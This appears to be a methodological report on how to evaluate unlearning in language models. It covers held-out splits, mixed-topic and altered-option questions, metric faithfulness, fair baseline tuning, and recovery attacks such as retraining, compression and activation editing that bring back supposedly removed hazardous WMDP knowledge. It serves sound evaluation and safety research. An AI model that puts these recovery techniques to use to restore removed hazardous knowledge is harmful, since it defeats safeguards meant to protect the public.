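Having many possible answers per question can limit overfitting, but this gives little protection on WMDP, where each question has only four options. Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the questions that remain hard and the answers that remain plausible, which for a model close to guessing means nearly every question and at most four answers. When a team picks from a fixed list of candidates, the number of answer options matters only through the standard error, which is just 13 percent smaller at 25 percent accuracy than at 50 percent. Feldman and colleagues' result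 doesn't cover TOFU's truth ratios or MUSE's word-overlap scores, because these don't count right answers among fixed options.

Similarity between configurations probably does limit overfitting while the model still has most of the target knowledge, but it is unclear whether it does so near chance accuracy. Two models that guess independently at 25 percent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5 percent of questions on average, even though their results are uncorrelated. But two damaged models that always choose option A get exactly the same questions right. An auditor should therefore calculate the correlation separately for the configurations near chance.

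The preserved rankings on ImageNet are not very reassuring for unlearning either. Those models ranged from about 21 to 83 percent accuracy, so small errors could hardly change their order, whereas successful unlearning methods cluster near 25 percent. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many entries have nearly equal scores, ranks can change a lot even without overfitting. A team can therefore be right that its method removes knowledge but have no good evidence that it works better than a competing method.

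Most of this evidence doesn't cover methods judged on two competing scores, such as removal and retention, because ImageNet and Kaggle normally rank models on one number. If a team fixes the formula for combining removal and retention in advance, the combination is another noisy score, and the earlier calculations apply. If the team can adjust the weights or the retention floor after seeing results, it has more chances to pick a configuration that scored well by luck. But real trade-offs between removal and retention may separate configurations clearly, which would reduce the bias. The studies of reuse don't show which effect is larger.

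Unlearning runs can often be described briefly. For someone who already knows RMU, a layer, a coefficient, a retain weight and a number of steps are enough to specify a run. On a small test, however, luck can still affect the score a lot, even when the description is very short. The table shows how far off a measured accuracy could be, with 95 percent confidence, under the formula above.

| Description | 50,000 items | 1,273 items | 100 items |
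|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (one of 256 configurations) | 1.0 points | 6.0 points | 21.5 points |
| 64 bits | 2.2 | 13.7 | 49 |
| 426 bits (lowest estimate for ResNet-152) | 5.5 | 34 | No useful limit |

For a method older than the benchmark, such as gradient ascent, Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert may need to be told only the settings. But RMU was introduced with WMDP, and NPO came after TOFU, so for these the expert would also need a description of the method. The formula gives upper limits on overfitting, and the typical error is much smaller. Still, the limit is reassuring for ImageNet but very weak for a benchmark with 100 questions.

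The summary-and-reproduce test has the same weakness. Choosing one of 200 configurations takes fewer than 8 bits, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17, so a 32-token summary can easily specify the chosen configuration. If that configuration scored well by luck and a rerun makes mostly the same errors, the reproduced model will score well too. Anyone adapting the test to unlearning should therefore also score the reproduced model on fresh questions. The test would be more useful for exposing a filter that depends on a long list of phrases copied from the forget questions, because the list wouldn't fit in the summary.

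Unlearning methods can suppress knowledge without removing it, a problem with no equivalent in the image studies. A classifier that does well on new photographs has the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, but a model that does badly on new forget questions may still have the knowledge. The name filter for TOFU and the shortcut in ECO's first WMDP classifier would both work just as well on new questions in the same style. Each can be described in one sentence, so a fresh agent could reproduce either result from a 32-token summary, even though neither method removes anything from the model's weights.

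## Choosing what to hold out: questions, concepts or whole forget sets

Held-out questions guard against overfitting only if they differ from the tuning questions in the way the claim requires. A company that deletes one customer's records makes a narrower claim than a researcher who recommends a method to other developers, so the two need different held-out material.

| Claim | What must stay unseen until the configuration is frozen | What the team may reuse |
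|---|---|---|
| These exact records are gone | Wordings and attacks, plus seeds if others will rerun the method | The records themselves |
| This body of knowledge is gone | Facts, with every question about them, or whole subtopics for a stricter test | The model and the questions about other facts |
| This method works on new deletion requests | Whole forget sets, with their data and questions | The model |
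| This method works on new models | Whole models, preferably from other developers | Forget sets, if the claim covers only those |

Every claim also needs sealed retain questions. A team can list what it wants to remove, but a retain test can only sample everything else the model knows.

### Exact records

Holding out data is hard when the task is to delete specific records, because there are no unseen records to test. If 40 question-answer pairs must be deleted, those 40 are the whole population, so there is no sampling error to correct for. Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on TOFU and MUSE for this reason. They argue that ordinary machine learning avoids tuning on test data because it aims to generalise, whereas the target in unlearning is the known forget set. They advise choosing configurations with measures a developer would have in practice, which rules out comparison with a retrained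 model. They leave open whether the reported measures must differ from those used to choose the configuration.

An unlearning configuration can work for one wording of a question and fail on another, so a team should write several wordings for each record, tune on some and hold out the rest. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses different wordings for training and testing in SUITE, a benchmark with 25 facts on each of four topics, such as the Challenger disaster. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so that a method couldn't succeed by fitting one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its test questions elicits it.

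A team can also overfit to an attack. In the 2023 competition, some of the attacks by Triantafillou and colleagues separated unlearned from retrained models with a single cut-off on their outputs. Others used two, because some unlearning methods produced outputs that varied less than those of retrained models, which a single cut-off couldn't always detect. A method tuned only against single cut-offs could match the typical output of retrained models and still be easy to detect, so teams should keep at least one kind of attack out of tuning.

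### How splits leak

A claim about a body of knowledge applies to more than the test items, so the held-out questions must cover facts that weren't used in tuning. A random split of the questions often doesn't ensure this.

Some questions are near-copies of each other. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that one WMDP question about the 2014 Jeep Cherokee appears twice and that two others both ask what "grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. They removed questions built from shared templates, then compared the rest by embedding, a numerical summary of meaning, and dropped those that were too similar. This cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, but most of the dropped questions were not actually near-copies.

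Splitting by question can also put the same person in both the selection and test data. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) chooses settings on 15 percent of its evaluation data and tests on the other 85 percent, which is better than no split. But if a team splits TOFU by question in these proportions, about three of each author's 20 questions go to the selection data, and nearly every author appears in both parts.

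A few duplicate names can reverse a conclusion. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people, unlearned them, retrained the model on some of those birth years and checked whether it recovered the others. In an early version it did, but a reviewer's question about duplicate names led to the discovery that a few names appeared more than once with different years. With unique names, retraining no longer recovered most of the knowledge for two of the three unlearning methods.

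Forget data can contain the answers to held-out questions, as the biology papers in WMDP's forget set do. This is acceptable if the claim is only that the model has lost what those papers contain, but a low score is then not evidence that the model has lost facts the papers omit.

When a method trains on the retain questions used to test it, its score can improve even though the model has lost knowledge. Peleg and colleagues ran NPO with a narrower set of training data. Accuracy rose from 27.7 to 76.5 percent on the retain questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent on other questions about equally close topics.

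### Grouping before splitting

These leaks have a common remedy, which is to put related questions into groups and split the groups.

1. Label each question with the fact it asks about and the person, event or tool that the fact concerns.
2. Link questions that share a fact. If the claim covers whole people or events, link questions that share one of those too.
3. Compare questions and answers by embedding, read the closest pairs and link the true duplicates.
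4. Treat all questions connected by links as one group, and assign whole groups at random to the selection part or the sealed part.
5. Search the forget data for answers to sealed questions. Remove those passages, or report covered and uncovered questions separately.

Linking near-duplicates wastes less data than deleting them, because a false match only makes a group larger. One way to check the split is to take a model that never had the knowledge, train it on the selection part and test it on the sealed part, where it should score near chance. Deeb and Roger ran this check on their birth-year data and got at most 31.2 percent on four-option questions. That was the highest score in a search over training settings, so luck may explain much of the excess over 25 percent.

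In an invented example, a team claims that a model has lost everything it knew about the novelist Ilse Marrow. The forget data is a short biography that omits four facts, and the evaluator has four open-ended questions about each omitted fact. The method suppresses only the facts it trains on. Whenever the model answers a selection question correctly, the team adds that fact to the forget data and runs the method again.

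| Fact | Item-level split (selection / sealed) | Grouped split (selection / sealed) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 2 / 2 | 4 / 0 |
| First novel | 1 / 3 | 4 / 0 |
| Literary prize | 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| Father's trade | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| **Sealed questions answered correctly** | **0 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The item-level split gives the team a question about every fact, so it patches all four and reports perfect removal. The model still answers every sealed question under the grouped split, as it would answer questions about any other fact about Marrow that the team hadn't included.

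### Facts missing from the forget data

Real unlearning methods can behave like the one in this example. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-2-7B-Chat ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors. They then ran gradient ascent on five of each author's pairs and left out the other five, as someone might if they didn't know everything a model had memorised about them. The retain set was all 20 pairs about each of the 180 other authors, which the model had also learned. The table gives the average probability of the true answer.

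| Unlearning steps | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts did become less likely, which on its own could look like forgetting that had spread. But facts about unrelated authors fell almost as far, so nearly all of the drop was general damage to the model. Kim and colleagues separate the two effects by subtraction. If $\Delta L$ is the rise in loss after one unlearning step of size $\eta$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on each set, the spread to omitted facts is

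$$\Delta L(\text{omitted}) - \Delta L(\text{retain}) \approx \eta\left(\langle g_{\text{requested}}, g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{requested}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle\right).$$

This stayed near zero throughout the run. They repeated the calculation on three larger forget sets and scaled the results to make them comparable. The spread was between −0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.57 to 0.97 for the requested facts.

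The results were worse when the request also included five pairs per author that the model had never learned. The probability for unrelated authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658, and the probability for the omitted facts fell to 0.382, again close to the figure for unrelated authors.

The step-by-step results come only from gradient ascent on facts the model learned in fine-tuning, and other evidence seems to point the other way. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that unlearning with a random 5 percent of the forget texts in WMDP and MUSE worked about as well as using all of them, if training ran longer. With 1 percent of the biology texts, RMU needed more than 70 passes instead of the usual one. They attribute much of the effect to a small set of keywords.

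The two findings are compatible because a random sample of biology papers still touches most subtopics, whereas Kim and colleagues removed particular facts from the request. But keywords can't be the whole explanation, because an author's name is also a keyword and forgetting didn't spread through it. The method and the kind of knowledge probably matter too. Pal and colleagues didn't test TOFU.

Holding out a whole subtopic would be a more direct test for hazardous knowledge. The first version of WMDP (Li et al.) had 345 questions on viral vectors among its 1,520 on biology. An evaluator could remove the papers on viral vectors from the forget data, set those questions aside until tuning is finished, and then check whether unlearning still lowers accuracy on them more than on harmless biology.

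### New requests and new models

A team can claim that a method will work on the next deletion request only after freezing the method's settings and running it on forget sets the team has never used. The 2023 competition's private re-split counts as a new request, but new images of the same concepts, as in the benchmark by Chew and colleagues, don't. The sample size is the number of requests, however many questions each one has. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) treats each entity as one request, removing one per run and averaging over 100 people from RWKU and 20 authors from TOFU. That average supports a claim about new requests only if the settings were tuned on other people and authors.

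Some methods need tuning for every request. *LLM unbranding* (2026), which removes knowledge of 20 commercial brands, chooses settings separately for each brand on a small validation set that mirrors the full test. Its results therefore support the tuning procedure as a whole, not any one configuration. To remove another brand, a user would have to write new validation questions and repeat the search.

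Peleg and colleagues tuned each method on the Challenger disaster with one Llama model, then used the same settings to remove all four SUITE topics in sequence from that model and others. The table shows the percentage of facts that at least one test question still elicited.

| Method | Challenger only, Llama | Four topics, Llama | Four topics, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4 | 38 | 6 |
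| NPO | 12 | 29 | 36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| JensUn++ (their own) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Gradient difference looks almost perfect on the topic used for tuning but poor on the full set. The new topics may not be the only reason, because removing several topics in sequence can also bring back earlier ones. Even JensUn++, which averages 3 percent on Llama, varies between requests, with 0 percent for three topics and 12 percent for the last.

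Gradient difference seems to work better on Ministral than on Llama, but it also lowered accuracy on retain questions more, by 13.2 points compared with 5.8. The same settings gave a different balance of removal and retention, so a test on a new model has to measure both. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *UnlearningSoup* that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. In their example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to a new model or dataset took another six.

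SUITE has only three topics besides the one used for tuning. If a method succeeded on all three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, because a method that works 37 percent of the time succeeds three times in a row about once in 20 tries. Twenty successes out of 20 would lower that limit to 14 percent. Both figures assume that the sealed requests are typical of future ones. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, warn that randomly chosen image classes can be a weak test, because similar knowledge survives in the classes that remain. So it makes sense to include some difficult requests on purpose, such as one to forget a person whose life overlaps with that of someone the model should remember.

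### When the set is too small to split

Splitting makes every score noisier. Half of WMDP's biology questions would give a standard error of about 1.8 points at 27 percent accuracy, compared with 1.2 for the full set. Grouping adds to the cost when questions in a group succeed or fail together. If each group has $m$ questions whose results have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

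$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With RWKU's 66 or so questions per person, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces 13,131 questions to the equivalent of about 1,750. TOFU's smallest forget set has two authors, so a grouped split leaves one on each side, which is too few to support any claim about authors in general.

The team can rotate the split by dividing the groups into five parts, choosing a configuration on four, scoring it on the fifth and repeating until every part has been held out once. Every question then contributes to the final average. Rotation needs no new unlearning runs if the team fixed the grid in advance and saved the answers, unless the sealed facts must also stay out of the forget data. In that case, new runs are needed because each rotation changes what the method trains on. The average describes the selection procedure rather than a particular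 model, because the team may choose different configurations in different rotations.

Rotation can't help once people have read all the questions and changed the method in response. New questions are the only clean option then, or when there are too few groups to divide. WMDP's 4,157 expert-written questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each, so 400 new ones would cost about $19,000 at that rate. For record deletion, new wordings are much cheaper because the facts and answers already exist. In either case, the team should also run the original model on the new questions, so that it doesn't mistake a change in difficulty for a change in how much was removed.

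## Testing with other question formats, metrics and recovery tests

Sealed questions correct for luck in choosing a configuration, but if they have the same format as the selection questions, they can't reveal knowledge that those questions missed.

Let $\hat F_Q(c)$ be the measured score of configuration $c$ on selection questions of kind $Q$, and $F_Q(c)$ the score it would get on an endless supply of them. For another kind of question, $Q'$, about the same facts,

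$$F_{Q'}(c)-\hat F_Q(c)=\underbrace{F_Q(c)-\hat F_Q(c)}_{\text{selection gap}}+\underbrace{F_{Q'}(c)-F_Q(c)}_{\text{gap between kinds}}.$$

Sealed questions of kind $Q$ measure only the selection gap. To measure the other gap, a team has to hold out a whole kind of test, which can be a question format, a metric or a recovery test. A recovery test checks whether removed knowledge returns after a further change to the model.

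Formats differ in difficulty, so their raw scores aren't comparable. It is fairer to compare how much of the removable score has gone:

$$\text{removal}=\frac{\text{original}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{original}-\text{reference}},$$

where the reference is a model that never had the knowledge. With made-up scores for the novelist Ilse Marrow, the calculation looks like this:

| Format | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Removal |
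|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 95% | 25% | 27% | 97% |
| Fill in the blank | 80% | 5% | 65% | 20% |

A team that tuned an unlearning method on four-option questions and then tested it on a thousand held-out questions in the same format would report near-perfect removal. Twenty fill-in-the-blank questions would be enough to reveal a problem with that result.

### Questions that mix forget and retain topics

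Most benchmarks keep forget and retain topics in separate questions, so a method can do well just by detecting which type a question is. Thaker and colleagues tested this in 2024 by making two small changes to existing questions.

One test on TOFU combined a question about an author to be forgotten with one about an author to be retained. A retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and correctly named the other, as it should. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors replied "I'm not sure I can help with that", which left the retain question unanswered. ECO's classifier classified the pair as a harmless query, and the model answered both questions correctly.

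Over the whole test, retain scores fell considerably for ECO and for the refusal method. Gradient ascent started lower but scored about the same with and without the added question. The scoring may exaggerate the damage a little, because when a model didn't give two separate answers, Thaker and colleagues compared its whole response with the correct retain answer. Extra text could therefore lower the precision part of the score.

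For WMDP, they altered the MMLU questions that measure retention by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's overall MMLU accuracy fell by 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with added adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

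Since RMU disrupts activations on forget data, a single term from that data is probably enough to make the model answer an unrelated question wrongly. Testing on more MMLU questions in the usual format would not have revealed this, because so few of them mention the forget topic. Users often mix topics, for example by asking a harmless question about hospital staffing during a pandemic.

*BLUR* (2025) repeats part of this result. It also combines TOFU questions and reports a significant fall in retain scores, although gradient ascent again lost little, falling from 0.323 to 0.308. Inserting forget terms into multiple-choice options hurt RMU on WMDP, but other methods on three other datasets were fairly robust to it. The collapse under altered options therefore seems to be a weakness of RMU and its relatives, while trouble with combined questions is more widespread.

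*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) improves on the paired format by having a language model write one natural question that covers both authors, with separate reference answers for the part to forget and the part to retain. An evaluator can then see whether a low score comes from the unlearned model refusing everything or confusing the two authors.

Once a test format is known, researchers start training on it. *SEPS* (2025) presents two methods that train on prompts containing a forget question and a retain question, in both orders. One of them pushes the model towards random output on the forget part and keeps its original behaviour on the rest. This is a reasonable fix, but paired questions can then no longer serve as an unseen format. An evaluator of such a method could instead use a passage that mentions the forgotten author in passing, followed by a question about something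 else.

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and keep some of them private. A team can do the same on a small scale, for example by tuning on multiple-choice and short-answer questions and holding out fill-in-the-blank and mixed-topic ones. The held-out formats should require a different task from the model. Changing the order of the options or the sentence before the question is a useful check for shortcuts, but the model is still answering four-option questions.

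Tests of retained knowledge also need unseen formats and topics. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used newly generated test cases to look for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed, and found losses that the standard benchmarks did not detect. A model can therefore keep its MMLU score and still become worse at things its users care about.

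### How well the metrics detect knowledge

Good results on one metric may not carry over to another, just as with question formats. *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early attempt to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model, measured success with its own "familiarity" score. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that the unlearning held up well on that score, but that the unlearned model differed less from the original on a trivia test.

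Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics themselves, using their 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it. The first group had learned facts about 20 TOFU authors from the original question-answer pairs, reworded answers or biographies. Some models in the second group had trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities, so a familiar style alone couldn't distinguish the two groups. Each group covered three versions of the data, five learning rates and two stopping points.

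If $m(M)$ is the metric's score for model $M$, with higher values meaning more knowledge, its *faithfulness* is the area under the ROC curve,

$$\Pr[m(M_{\text{with}})>m(M_{\text{without}})]+\tfrac12\Pr[m(M_{\text{with}})=m(M_{\text{without}})],$$

for one model drawn at random from each group. They also measured *robustness*, using about 400 unlearned models. They left out any that had lost more than 20 percent of their general usefulness, along with any that the metric itself didn't count as unlearned.

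One robustness test compresses the model by storing its weights with less precision. This adds no information, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the metric had failed to detect knowledge the model already had. The test result is $\min(m/m', 1)$, where $m$ is the score before compression and $m'$ is the score after.

The other test briefly retrains the unlearned model on the forget data and does the same to a reference model that never learned the facts in it. If their scores rise by $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ respectively, the result is $\min(\Delta_{\text{ref}}/\Delta_{\text{unl}}, 1)$. A low value means that the unlearned model learned the facts faster than the reference model, probably because it had kept some of them.

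| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership attack (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

ROUGE is less faithful because a model can match the common words in an answer without knowing the fact. ROUGE's value of 0.48 for retraining means that unlearned models regained their scores roughly twice as fast as the reference. The membership attack separates the two groups well but is unreliable after compression.

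Small differences in the table are too uncertain to support conclusions. With 30 models in each group, an area of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.06 even if the models are treated as independent, and models that share training data are not fully independent.

The results also depend on the models. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They argue that the original robustness formulas reward a metric whose score drops for irrelevant reasons, such as compression garbling the text. They replaced the retraining formula with

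$$1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ref}}|},$$

which penalises differences in both directions. ROUGE then scored only 0.20 for retraining, and the truth ratio 0.23.

The new formula can't fully explain the lower scores. When the unlearned model gains more than the reference, with $r=\Delta_{\text{ref}}/\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ between 0 and 1, the old formula gives $r$ and the new one gives $2r/(1+r)$, which is higher, so a value of 0.48 would become 0.65. The change in the set of models is a more likely cause, since Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low score to unlearned models recovering quickly.

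The metrics rank quite differently in image-and-text models. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to a version of LLaVA. BLEU, another word-overlap score, ranked first of 13 metrics and ROUGE second, with ROUGE scoring 0.96 for retraining. Accuracy on classification questions had a faithfulness of only 0.60. So a metric that did well on TOFU needs to be checked again on other kinds of model and data.

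The same paper shows why evaluators should always run the reference models through the full scoring procedure. Its combined forget score is 0.687 for the model that still has the knowledge and 0.696 for the model that never had it. Gradient difference scores 0.781, far above both. A reader who saw only the unlearned models' scores would conclude that gradient difference removed the knowledge best.

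The results also depend on how the model generates its answers. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. *Leak@k* found that almost all existing methods fail when the model instead samples its answers, as deployed chatbots usually do. If each sample reveals the fact with probability $q$, at least one of $k$ independent samples does so with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. A model that gives the right answer 5 percent of the time can score zero under greedy decoding, but it has a 92 percent chance of giving that answer at least once in 50 samples. A reference model should get the same number of samples, since 50 guesses at a yes-or-no question nearly always include the right one.

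### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for the knowledge in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* with image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. They froze everything except the last layer, trained a new last layer (a linear probe) on all the data, including the forgotten class, and measured accuracy again.

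Probe results mean little without the same test on a model retrained without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, training on random labels reduced accuracy on one forgotten class from 94 percent to 0, and the probe brought it back to 92.5 percent. But a model retrained without that class reached 77.4 percent under the same probe, evidently because features learned from other animals and vehicles are good enough to recognise a new class given labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 85.2 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for the unlearned one.

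In another experiment, they applied the unlearning methods to the last layer alone and left the earlier layers unchanged. Training with random labels again reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0, with 93.4 percent accuracy on the retained classes. The output scores were as good as those from unlearning the full model, although the features hadn't changed.

Lee, Kim and Jo use a more direct method for language models, called activation patching. It needs the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference:

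1. Give the same question and true answer to the original and the reference.
2. At one layer, replace the original's activations at the answer positions with the reference's, and let the original finish the calculation. Record how far the log-probability of the true answer falls, and call this $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ for layer $\ell$.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$.
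4. Compare the two falls over the layers where the reference made a noticeable difference.

If the knowledge has gone from a layer, the unlearned model's activations should hurt the original as much as the reference's do. If it is still there, the original can read it and the probability hardly falls. The score for one question is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}},$$

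where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it has gone as completely as in the reference.

This score had the highest faithfulness of the 20 metrics, at 0.971, and was also the most robust overall. It can reveal uneven removal within a single model. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts, so nearly all of its apparent forgetting was in the output.

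The evidence comes only from TOFU, though, and the 0-to-1 scale requires a retrained model. Without one, an evaluator can still rank methods by the average fall in step 3, which gave almost the same order. Because scores are clipped, a badly damaged model can also score 1, so the result should be reported with a retention score. The suggested cut-off of 0.77 for calling a model clean was itself selected to best separate the same 60 models used to test the metric.

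### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

With so many metrics available, a team can make its method look better by choosing which ones to report. Suppose a new method is no better than a baseline, and the team compares them on 12 metrics with independent errors. There is a 46 percent chance that the new method will appear better on at least one metric at the 5 percent significance level. If the team also picks among 40 configurations, it is choosing from 480 scores. Chance is then expected to inflate the best score by 3.0 standard errors, up from 2.2 with 40 configurations and a single metric. Metrics computed from the same answers are far from independent, so the real increase is smaller.

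Fresh questions would correct only for the part of this choice that was due to luck, because metrics measure different things and one may consistently favour a method. When Lee, Kim and Jo added the patching score to the formula, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, and NPO swapped ranks with a variant called SimNPO. The ranking of methods in OpenUnlearning also depends on which metrics are included. Each formula is defensible, so a team that compares the results before choosing a formula can often get the answer it prefers.

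The remedy is to write down the main metric, and the rule for combining it with others, before scoring any configuration. If the team has already seen scores, it can include the choice of metric in the split-half experiment by picking both the metric and the configuration on half A, then scoring that pair on half B. This measures how much of the result on half A was due to luck. Scoring the configuration with a metric that played no part in the choice then gives some idea of how much the result depends on the metric. Ideally this metric should come from a different family, since ROUGE and BLEU are too similar for one to be a useful check on the other. A team that tuned on word overlap could use a patching score, for example.

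### What recovery tests measure

A recovery test measures how hard it is to restore the knowledge, which matters most when outsiders can download and modify the model. Some recovery tests change the model without supplying anything about the forget topic, for example by compressing the model or training it on unrelated text. If the model then gives the forget answers again, it had probably kept them. Other tests show the model part of the forget data again. These need the control that Dorna and colleagues use, because any model would learn something from that data.

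Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests add so much new information that they reteach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. They also found that many evaluations depend on spurious correlations, so published results may make unlearning look better or worse than it is. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible and take account of the task on which the knowledge matters. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others is consistent with the first recommendation.

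*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning works, because it ignores what the model writes. Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate recovery. In an informal experiment with two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, a recovery test raised biology accuracy by about 25 points, but only 40 and 47 percent of the newly correct answers came with an explanation that supported them. Among answers that had been right all along, only 63 and 60 percent had a supporting explanation, so part of the shortfall was due to unlearning having damaged the models' writing. An evaluator should read or grade a sample of free-text answers before reporting that hazardous knowledge has come back.

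Reporting the most successful of many recovery tests inflates the result too. If 20 tests with independent errors have no effect on a model with 27 percent accuracy on 400 questions, the best of them will still seem to recover about 4 percentage points. The evaluator can avoid this by picking the strongest test on half of the questions and measuring recovery on the other half.

### Keeping one recovery test unused

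A team that tunes against one recovery test will tend to choose configurations that resist that test in particular. The team may put the score after retraining into the search objective, or it may informally discard models that fail. Either way, the final score on that test is weak evidence about whether other methods could recover the knowledge.

Different tests find different weaknesses. Pal reports that vulnerability to retraining on the forget topic differs substantially from vulnerability to training on other topics, even though both change the model's weights. In the informal Llama experiment, a model unlearned with RMU regained 57 percent of its lost biology accuracy when the experimenter edited its activations and 92 percent after training on unrelated material. Testing only with activation edits would have underestimated how much accuracy the model could regain.

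The team should therefore leave at least one kind of recovery test unused until it has frozen the configuration, and that test should work differently from the ones used in tuning. If the team tunes against retraining, a longer run of the same retraining is a useful extra check but hardly an unseen one. Compression or patching would be an unseen test. Dorna and colleagues consider these tests better suited to a final audit than to routine use, because they require extra computation and access to the weights.

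Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that their patching score is stable enough to replace many recovery tests. That may be reasonable for screening models that nobody has tuned for a high patching score. Once developers tune models to raise the score, its correlation with actual recovery could weaken, and only a recovery test would show whether it has.

Chen and colleagues used sealed recovery tests. They chose each method's checkpoint using its forget and retention scores on the same questions they report, so those scores may be inflated. But they ran the recovery tests and other attacks only afterwards, so selection on those results can't have inflated them.

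Their results also show how such a test can mislead. Gradient ascent got the best combined robustness score, 0.881, but its retention score was only 0.066, compared with 0.421 for the original model, and an attacker can recover little from a model that can barely answer anything. The original model, before any unlearning, scored 0.759 for robustness and the retrained model scored 0.776, so a method that scores 0.77 could resemble either. Before sealing a recovery test, a team should check that it clearly separates these two reference models. The team can do this without scoring any of the configurations it is tuning.

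## Giving every method the same search

Most unlearning papers claim that a new method beats older ones. This claim can be wrong even if every score is accurate. If a team tries hundreds of configurations of its own method but runs each baseline once with default settings, its method may win only because it was tuned more.

### How tuning alone creates a lead

Suppose two methods have equal merit. Configurations of either one have an average true accuracy of 45 percent on WMDP's biology questions, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points, and all do the same damage to other knowledge. A team tries 200 configurations of its own method and $k$ of the baseline, and reports the lowest score for each. If the errors are independent, the best-of-$k$ formula gives an expected lead of

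$$(m_{200}-m_k)\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is 1.4 points, the standard error on 1,273 questions.

| Baseline configurations tried | Reported lead | Lead on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 points | 13.2 points |
| 5 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the lead remains on fresh questions, because the winning configuration is better than the baseline's. Testing on sealed questions therefore can't reveal this problem, but tuning the baseline can. Giving the baseline even 20 tries removes about two thirds of the lead. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) describes the same effect in ordinary machine learning. When validation and test scores are correlated, training more models raises the test score of the one with the best validation score. Papers usually omit how many models the researchers trained, so results from different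 teams aren't directly comparable.

The calculation treats the default settings as an average configuration. Good defaults would shrink the lead, but defaults chosen for another model or dataset may be worse than average. Yang and colleagues show that slightly changing two settings can alter unlearning results dramatically.

Running baselines with default settings is still an accepted practice. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses the same model, data and scoring scripts for every baseline "for fairness", but takes the baselines' loss weights and training lengths from the original papers or from OpenUnlearning. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also uses OpenUnlearning's defaults. For WMDP, it trains the baselines on the question-answer pairs themselves because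 the original forget data was not publicly available, so the defaults are even less certain to suit the task.

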